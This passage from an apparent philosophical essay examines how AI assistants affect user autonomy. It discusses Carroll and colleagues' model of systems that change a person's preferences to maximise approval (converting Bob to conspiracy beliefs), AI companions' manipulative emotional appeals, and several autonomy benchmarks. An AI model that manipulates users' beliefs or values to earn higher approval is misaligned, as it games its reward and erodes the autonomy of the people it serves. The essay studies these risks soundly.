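Perhaps approval fails because people give it at the wrong moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied systems that try to maximise a person's approval and whose actions can also change her state of mind. In their model, θ (theta) stands for that state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R(a, θ) is the score she gives action a in that state.

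Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob scores being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same action at +100. Suppose ordinary Bob scores being left alone at zero. The table shows the total if the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row (actions a₁, a₂ and a₃). θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are his state of mind at each action, and θ₄ is his state of mind afterwards.

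| Whose approval counts | Sum the system tries to maximise | Total for converting Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + R(a₃, θ₃) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | R(a₁, θ₄) + R(a₂, θ₄) + R(a₃, θ₄) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the start | R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₁) + R(a₃, θ₁) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

If approval counts at each moment, a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the system can change a person permanently. If the changed person would on average give sufficiently higher scores than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. Planning less far ahead does not reliably prevent such influence, because some of it raises scores immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention at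 once and loses the user's trust only later. If approval counts at the end, the system does better by converting Bob even with a single step.

Counting Bob's initial approval protects ordinary Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it will keep him one, and push him back if he begins to have doubts. Initial approval can also lead a person into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike being a poet. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry despite his misery.

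They compared eight standards and found that each one either allows influence that people would not want or is so cautious that it may rule out any action. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's could make the influence seem good. Suppose the system teaches mathematics to a boy who hates it, and he comes to love it. His scores before and after could be identical to Bob's, but few people would object. So knowing what Bob would approve of in every state of mind is not enough to tell whether the influence was acceptable.

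Christman could reply that the model omits what he cares about most. Bob scores the system's actions but cannot directly score how it changed him, and Carroll and colleagues agree that letting people do so would be useful. If the converted Bob would be appalled to learn how the system converted him, he fails Christman's test, as he should. But he might be grateful. Some users in Sharma's sample who adopted false beliefs thanked Claude, and summaries of their conversations include the phrase "you've opened my eyes".

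### Asking an idealised judge

A defender of the test can change who gives the approval instead of when the user gives it. The test would then count the approval of an improved version of Paula, and the defender would have to decide how much to improve her.

The imagined judge needs more than full information and perfect reasoning. The philosopher Susan Babbitt imagined giving the deferential wife complete information, sound reasoning about how to achieve her ends, and the ability to picture vividly the consequences of each choice. Babbitt thought the wife would still choose deference, because regarding herself as inferior to men is part of who she is. To object on the wife's behalf, the judge would also need self-respect. Similarly, the judge must know what better options are like to notice that Paula's are poor, and must not be afraid of her son to object to the password. With these additions,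 the judge meets nearly all of Mackenzie's conditions.

Such a judge might give good verdicts, but the real Paula still has to be examined. Without knowing whether she is free, competent and self-respecting, nobody can tell whether her own yes is reliable or whether the imagined judge's should replace it. The judge's approval does not show whether she meets those conditions either. The improved Paula might approve of letting her son manage her money, since a free and well-informed woman could reasonably choose that, but the real Paula still could not get the password back if she wanted it.

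If the endorsement test uses the user's actual approval, it bears directly on authenticity but can miss the other six conditions. It could instead use the approval she would give if she were free, competent and self-respecting, but that assumes those conditions are met, and somebody has to check separately whether she meets them.

Intermediate versions also have this problem. Christman requires competence as a separate condition, so his test needs information that the person's approval does not provide. Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing which version of a person to privilege is itself a value judgement, and that a system serving that version may still lead the real person away from it, as Derek's system did.

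The imagined judge could still help a designer find problems with a product. A designer who asks whether a woman with real alternatives would accept an assistant that shows only two accounts will start to think about those alternatives. But this exercise cannot show whether a particular user has them.

### Approval as a veto

A more modest proposal treats the user's approval as necessary but not sufficient. The assistant stops if she refuses, but her approval leaves other questions open. This avoids taking Paula's contentment as proof that all is well. It also limits paternalism, since nobody can use the other conditions to force on her a kind of help she has refused.

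The proposal works only for users who notice a reason to object and can act on it. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which users mistook some manipulative behaviours of conversational AI for ordinary help. It also cites a study finding that AI companions' emotional appeals can keep users talking when they try to say goodbye. A veto gives little protection if the system makes it hard to use. Paula would not think it her place to object, and if she did object, her son could reinstall the assistant. A veto might help to reveal that a user lacks freedom or self-respect, but using it requires some of both.

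It is also unclear who holds the veto when a person changes. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to order fast food, it has to override either her earlier instruction or her present request.

One solution is to give every version of the person a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a system unambiguously desirable if, for every state of mind θ the person could reach, having the system gets a total score at least as high as having it do nothing. This test rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, since ordinary Bob objects. But it could also rule out the mathematics lessons, which the boy hates at first. In Bob's case, the only system that passes is one that never acts.

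Doing nothing can also cause harm. If Irene has relied on her assistant for three years to pay her bills, and it stops because of a misunderstanding, she may lose her electricity. A veto should therefore let her take back a task gradually or hand it to someone else, as well as stop everything at once. Such a veto is a sensible limit on what an assistant may do, but a poor way to find out what a user has lost.

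### Approval before and after

Another proposal is to ask the user in advance, ask again later, and trust her approval only if the answers agree. Advance approval has authority, as in Killmister's example of Odysseus, who had his crew keep him on board while the ship passed the Sirens. Alice's instruction about fast food is a similar case. Later approval reflects what the user could not have known at the start, including how it feels to live with the arrangement.

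Answers a user gives at two different times are better evidence than a single answer. If Irene had said in her first year that she always wanted to understand her own finances, and the assistant reminded her of this in her third, she would have a reason to take some tasks back. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, as people do in relationships, and that models that remember a user's values could reduce distortion.

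The second question is more useful if the user has learned something relevant in between. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models. In its questionnaire, participants rate the accuracy of an assistant's advice again after researchers have partly explained the experiment. A fall in the ratings would suggest that their earlier approval depended on not having that information. Another option is to ask after a month without the assistant, when the user has had to read a bank statement again.

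When a person's answers disagree, somebody has to decide which one to trust. Derek says yes and then no, and his second answer seems more reliable because he now knows what being a poet is like. Bob and the boy learning mathematics both say no and then yes, but Bob's second answer seems less reliable because the system has changed his beliefs, while the boy's second answer seems better than his first. To tell these cases apart, one has to know whether the person understands more or only believes differently, which is a question about competence and freedom from manipulation.

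Agreement between the answers can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people again may not undo an earlier influence, since someone a system has already changed may say she wants to stay as she is. Paula's answers would agree for another reason, which is that she was deferential about money before she used an assistant. She would have said yes in advance and would say yes now. Asking twice can reveal changes since the first answer but would miss a shortfall that was already there.

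The developer did not cause Paula's deference and so might reply that it is not his responsibility, but his product may strengthen it. Before she had the assistant, she at least had to open the bank's letters and ask someone what they meant.

### A separate question for each condition

The last proposal is to replace the single question with several. The assistant, or a person, could ask Paula the following:

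- Could you stop using the assistant tomorrow, and would anyone object?
- Which other accounts did you look at?
- When did you last check its work yourself?
- Would you still want to leave money to others if you thought about how that began?
- Why did you choose this fund?
- When did you last go against its advice, and how did you feel about it?
- Whom does the bank phone when there is a problem?

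Irene and Paula gave the same answer to the monthly question, but they would answer nearly all of these differently. Most of them concern events, which a contented person can report accurately even if she sees nothing wrong with them. Specific questions can also separate things that a general one combines. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, but who also called the abuse painful and bad. Someone who asked only whether she wanted to stay would have heard yes and not learned how she judged the abuse.

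The answers are still self-reports. Paula may say she could stop tomorrow because she has never tried, and the overconfident students would have said they understood the mathematics. Watching what she can do is a better test of competence. It also matters who asks. If the assistant asks her these questions, her answers go into a log that her son reads, so she is unlikely to say frankly whether he would object.

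Evaluators may also reward phrases such as "but you know best" instead of real support, such as giving Paula the password or teaching her to read a statement. Sharma and colleagues found that the model grading replies in their preference-model test sometimes classified identical advice differently because one reply added a remark of this kind.

Christman has a deeper objection to any list of this kind. According to Killmister, he once argued that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he could imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. If Paula wants her son to run her affairs, using the list seems to mean finding fault with a life she has chosen.

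His argument supports letting Paula keep the arrangement if she wants it, but it does not show that she has the options, skills or standing that Irene has. If a daughter or a social worker learns from Paula's answers that she has only seen two accounts, they have a reason to show her the others, but not to move her money without asking her.

If we ask about each dimension separately, we can keep endorsement as the test of authenticity without expecting it to cover the rest. Some of the questions should not go to the user. For example, Paula probably doesn't know whom the bank phones, but the bank could tell us.

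## How to weigh and measure changes on different dimensions

Assessing the seven conditions separately gives seven answers, but people who have to act often need one. A daughter wants to know whether an assistant has been good for her mother, and a developer wants to know whether to release an update. To reach one answer, someone has to decide how much of one condition is worth a given amount of another.

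Suppose Marta, a 52-year-old part-time bookkeeper with a worn hip, has used an AI assistant for six months. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for how fully she met each of Mackenzie's seven conditions before she started and meets them now.

| Condition | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| Opportunity | 3 | 8 | The assistant found remote jobs and a course she can afford |
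| Competence | 7 | 5 | She used to work through decisions on paper and now asks the assistant |
| Authenticity | 7 | 6 | She has picked up some of its enthusiasm for self-employment |
| Accountability | 7 | 4 | When her sister asks why she wants to leave her job, she forwards the assistant's summary |
| Self-evaluative attitudes | 4 | 6 | She is surer that her work is worth something |
| Social recognition | 4 | 6 | Her manager has begun to answer her letters |

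If we average the scores within each dimension, her self-determination has risen from 4.5 to 7, her self-governance has fallen from 7 to 5.5, and her self-authorization has risen from 5 to 5.3.

### Three rules for one set of scores

The simplest rule is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. If all seven conditions count equally, Marta's total rises from 38 to 41, so she is better off. But equal weights are also a choice, and they give self-authorization three sevenths of the total weight, because it has three conditions and the other dimensions have two each. If the three dimensions count equally instead, the sum of their averages rises from 16.5 to 17.8. If self-governance counts twice as much as each of the others, the sum falls from 23.5 to 23.3.

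The scores are also open to dispute. A second rater might notice that most of the remote jobs require a degree Marta doesn't have, and give her 5 for opportunity instead of 8. Her total would then be 38, the same as before she had the assistant. A weighted sum also lets a gain on one condition make up for a loss on any other. If her employer began reading her conversations and her freedom fell to 4, her original total of 41 would drop only to 39, and she would still count as better off than before she had the assistant.

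Another rule sets a minimum for every dimension, and a high score on one dimension cannot make up for falling below the minimum on another. A third gives priority to self-governance, so the other two dimensions matter only if self-governance has not changed. The table shows what each rule implies for Marta.

| Rule | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the seven conditions, equally weighted | 38 | 41 | Better |
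| Minimum of 4 on every dimension | Passes | Passes | Acceptable both times |
| Minimum of 5 on every dimension | Fails on self-determination | Passes | Better |
| Minimum of 6 on every dimension | Fails on self-determination and self-authorization | Fails on self-governance and self-authorization | Unacceptable both times |
| Priority for self-governance | 7 | 5.5 | Worse |

Self-governance might deserve priority because Marta uses her judgement and values to decide whether the new jobs are worth having, so a loss of self-governance affects how she assesses everything else. But if self-governance always takes priority, the smallest loss of it outweighs any gain on the other dimensions. If an assistant helped a woman leave a violent husband and her self-governance slipped from 7 to 6.9, she would count as less autonomous than before. Khader's objection also applies, since a dimension that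 always takes priority looks like the real core of autonomy.

A minimum seems the best of the three rules for deciding when to worry about someone. It detects serious losses that gains elsewhere would offset in a sum, without making every small lapse decisive. It should apply to each condition separately, because an average can hide a low score, as Marta's self-authorization average of 5.3 hides her 4 for accountability. The rule gives no guidance about gains and losses above the minimum, and the person herself has the best claim to decide how to weigh those. Marta, for example, may be glad to do less working out on paper if she gets a better job in return.

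A developer can't claim the same right to make trades for a user that she has to make them for herself. If an update gives most users new opportunities but causes a few to lose a skill, the average user gains, but no individual user has agreed to the trade. The developer still has to choose a design, but can reduce the problem by letting users change the settings that cause the trade.

### What the assessment is for

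Mackenzie lets the importance of each condition vary with context, which can reverse the verdict on Marta even under a weighted sum. The next table gives weighted averages of Marta's scores for three purposes. The conditions that matter most for each purpose count three times.

| Purpose | Conditions counted three times | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting to a hip operation | Competence, authenticity, accountability | 6.2 | 5.5 |
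| Finding a better job | Opportunity, competence, social recognition | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Her life as a whole | None | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Marta is in a stronger position at work than she was six months ago, but a weaker one to decide about her hip. The weights for the operation follow Mackenzie's advice to doctors, but a surgeon needs to know whether Marta understands the operation well enough to consent, rather than her average score. Consent requires a minimum level of understanding, and she could be well above it despite her losses. The purpose of the measurement therefore affects whether to use an average or a minimum, as well as how to weight the dimensions. Her low accountability score would still give the surgeon a reason to ask what she hopes to be able to do after the operation, especially if she says only that the assistant recommended it.

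Health advice can be good by one standard and bad by another. *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging* (Tiribelli and Calvaresi, 2024) discusses software that suggests exercise, diets and treatments to older people. The software can improve their self-control and independence, but it may also offer them a biased or reduced set of options, and a medically correct suggestion may conflict with their moral or cultural values. An assessor who looked only at whether Marta walks further each week would not notice if her plan also asked her to break a religious fast. Tiribelli and Calvaresi conclude that only a multidimensional concept of autonomy can capture such risks.

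Workers and the people who build their software may want different things. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes a survey that asked workers and developers the same questions about how AI should behave, so that researchers could compare their priorities. The workers also rated, on a five-level scale, how much a task would need their collaboration to be done effectively. This rating is useful for judging efficiency, but a worker might want to keep a task that AI could do without her. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,193 software developers could explain in their own words what they did not want AI to handle and why. Open questions like these are a better way to learn how workers would weigh the conditions, though only 14.9% of the developers contacted replied, and people in other jobs, such as bookkeepers, may see things differently.

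### Is it paternalistic to act on a low score?

A company that scores its users' autonomy may want to act on the score. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Weng, Mi and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies continuously monitor users' dependence on AI and their perceived autonomy, and adjust how often and how strongly algorithms intervene. The company behind Marta's assistant might notice that she has stopped giving her own reasons, and make the assistant stop recommending jobs to her. But she wanted the recommendations, and she never agreed that accountability mattered more than the time she was saving.

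Critics could call this paternalism, because the company has replaced her weights with its own and limited her choices for her own good. It has also had to watch her continuously, which reduces her freedom. The policy would most burden people who already have few options and little recognition. Khader has the same worry about mixed accounts of autonomy, but here a company would also have a number to justify its interference.

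Defenders of such scores can reply that a low score is a reason to offer support and information, not to override anyone. The company could tell Marta that she has relayed the assistant's reasons in most of her recent decisions, and offer to have it set out the considerations and leave the choice to her. She could decline the offer. This fits Mackenzie's principle of equal respect. Weng and colleagues similarly recommend that users be able to reject recommendations, adjust how much the system intervenes and return easily to making decisions themselves, and they warn against covert personalization.

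The right kind of support depends on the user's difficulty. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for AI with human-like manners, recommends that a system interrupt the conversation and give emergency contacts when a user is in acute physical danger. For a user with a lasting physical burden, it recommends non-judgemental support and privacy, with no automatic referral to crisis services. For example, someone who mentions her chronic pain every evening should not get a helpline number each time. For a user at risk of losing her grip on reality, it recommends accuracy over agreement.

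The reply is convincing if the support is easy to refuse, like the question that Denise could turn off. Defaults remain a difficulty, because the company has to decide how the assistant behaves before Marta has expressed any preference. Every default reflects somebody's weights, but one that she can see and change imposes much less on her than one she doesn't know about.

Sometimes others may rightly decide for a person, as when a patient cannot understand an operation at all. But someone first has to assess whether she can make that particular decision, and the hospital's treatment of Ms B. shows that even psychiatrists can do this badly. Six months of conversations about jobs would be no evidence that Marta can't decide about her hip.

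### Testing the assistant

Marta's scores are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Researchers have often tested assistants instead of their users, because they can ask every assistant the same question and compare the answers. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment, and tests six ways in which an assistant might support it.

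For each behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rate them. They kept the best 2,000 and chose 500 varied ones from these, which gave 3,000 tests across all the behaviours. They ran the tests on 20 assistants, and another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault on a list. In one test, a statistics student wants help working out why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables, without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions and scored ten, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

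The table gives the average score for each behaviour. The last column is an interpretation, since Sturgeon and colleagues drew on theories of agency other than Mackenzie's.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for something but leaves out crucial information | 12.8% | Authenticity, since the help should fit what she wants |
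| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, ahead of money | 41.6% | Freedom from manipulation; authenticity |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 30.7% | Competence |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and intends to act on its answer | 38.7% | Accountability |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% | Competence |
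| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 37.2% | Social recognition, indirectly |

Deferring decisions most closely matches accountability, because a user who makes her own decision is more likely to have reasons for it. The link between social boundaries and recognition is looser, but an assistant that agrees to be a user's boyfriend may take the place of people who could recognize her. The six tests don't measure opportunity, because none of them concerns the options a user really has.

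The overall score is the average of the six dimension scores, so each dimension has equal weight. Anthropic's models had the best overall score but were the worst of the five developers' at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 23.3% against 56.2% for Meta's. Someone who cared mainly about manipulation would therefore rank Anthropic's models last instead of first.

The charge of paternalism also applies to the scoring. In the tests of important decisions, the assistant loses points for making the decision, even though the user gives reasons, such as stress, for wanting it to. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users could prefer assistants with lower scores, such as an experienced user who knows that her question is ambiguous and wants a good guess at once. They also grant that a reasonable person could consider close relationships with an assistant less dangerous than they assume.

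As a check on the marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the automatic marker, o3, had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human score, while the agreement between one person and the rest averaged only 0.32. o3 was therefore closer to the typical human view than individual people were, but people disagreed widely about what supports agency. People agreed with o3 most about deferring decisions (0.72) and least about encouraging learning (0.29).

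The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers ten models that were current in 2026. It turns 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 criteria, 40 of them adapted from Sturgeon's work. One model plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns and tries to make the assistant fail, and another judges whether the behaviour in question occurred.

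On the criteria from Sturgeon's benchmark, assistants showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%. These figures are pass rates, while the earlier scores were points out of ten, so comparing them doesn't show whether assistants have improved. Assistants did worst on learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviours, such as doing the user's work for her, in only 16.3% of conversations.

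One simulated user was choosing between a stable job and an offer in another city. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra began by asking about costs and career growth, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, it admitted it had been too certain and returned to discussing the trade-offs. Sturgeon's tests stop after one reply, so they could not have detected these changes.

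The rankings also depend on the weights. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of the ten models at avoiding undesirable behaviours when every conversation counts equally, but fourth when every benchmark counts equally. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore advise against relying on one ranking. They publish a label, modelled on food labels, with separate grades for areas such as agency and learning, so that readers can decide which matter to them. But the label also gives an overall grade, and many readers will probably look only at that.

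Because the simulated users push hard, the failure rates do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. An assistant could also pass every test without making anyone more autonomous, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. If Marta ignores the assistant's guiding questions and copies the answer from another website, the assistant can score highly for encouraging learning without having helped her.

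Other recent tests, of assistants that act for people, come closer to measuring the freedom condition. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) measures whether an assistant serves its user when working through a platform whose interests differ from the user's. Among 17 models, the most faithful were also the least intrusive. The assistants had more trouble with the platform's requests for data and the user's own consent rules than with how the platform ranked the options. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant stops to ask before it acts. Every model stopped less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action, so a developer who only asked a model what it ought to do would overestimate how much say its users have.

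### Asking people how autonomous they feel

Surveys of perceived autonomy, most of which use self-determination theory, measure the user instead of the assistant. They can detect an obvious loss of control. In the second of Weng's two experiments, 269 people imagined buying a laptop with the help of AI. For some, the AI only supplied information and filters. For others, it suggested several laptops, and they adjusted the list and chose. The rest could only confirm a laptop the AI had picked. This last group felt less autonomous than the people who chose from suggestions, even after the researchers controlled for how much they depended on the AI.

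But people who reported depending more on the AI also reported more autonomy, by about a fifth of a point for each extra point of dependence. Weng and colleagues mean functional dependence, not addiction, and argue that it can empower people who keep the final decision. This may be right, but nobody in the experiment used an AI system or had time to lose a skill. The researchers also did not vary dependence separately, so they cannot tell whether relying on AI makes people feel autonomous or whether people who feel autonomous rely on it more readily. In either case, Marta might report more autonomy than before, since she still makes the final choice and feels more confident. A survey would then not show that her judgement had weakened.

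Researchers also use the word "autonomy" for different things. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel et al., 2025) reviewed 22 studies published between 2011 and early 2024. Most of the questionnaires asked about feelings of control, choice or being oneself, but only two studies used the same one. Other studies measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In a typical task, a participant presses a key, hears a tone and estimates the time between them. People tend to judge the interval shorter when the action was their own, so researchers treat a short estimate as a sign of agency. This method doesn't rely on self-report, but it concerns control over a keypress and has little to do with whether a person runs her life by her own values.

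Only one of the 22 studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed used a relational definition of autonomy. In that study, older people said in interviews that a companion robot's human-like appearance could increase or decrease their autonomy, depending partly on whether the robot seemed paternalistic. The studies mostly examined single tasks and the robot's interface, with little on how robots affect people's wider lives. All of the robots had bodies, so the findings may not apply to an assistant on a phone.

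Some newer questionnaires focus on the AI system more than on the person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents scales, tested on 409 people, for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the two feel like a team. A user could give high ratings on both to an assistant that makes all her decisions. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a scale for whether an AI agent seems to share the user's values, goals and preferences. The score is not a reliable measure of authenticity, because it would also rise if the assistant had changed the user's values to match its own. Marta, who now shares her assistant's enthusiasm for self-employment, might rate it higher than she would have six months ago.

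### What remains unmeasured

Competence is the easiest condition to test because researchers can compare what a person does with and without an assistant, but they have rarely done so over long periods. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating whether repeated support leaves a user more, equally or less able to act alone. Possible warning signs include fewer attempts to do things independently and more distress when the assistant is unavailable. The proposal has no results yet, but it would suit Marta better than any single test, since her loss built up over months.

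Existing measures capture only part of accountability. The survey in *You Shall Not Pass!* included a published scale of how accountable people feel in their work. But a person can feel accountable without having her own reasons for a decision, so a researcher would also have to ask Marta why she made one and see how she answers an objection. Similarly, the questionnaires cover feelings of control but not self-respect.

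None of these instruments measures opportunity or social recognition. To score Marta's opportunities, a researcher would have to find out which of the jobs she could get, perhaps by following up her applications. To score recognition, the researcher would have to look at the people around her, for example by counting how many of her letters her manager answered in the six months before she got the assistant and in the six months after.
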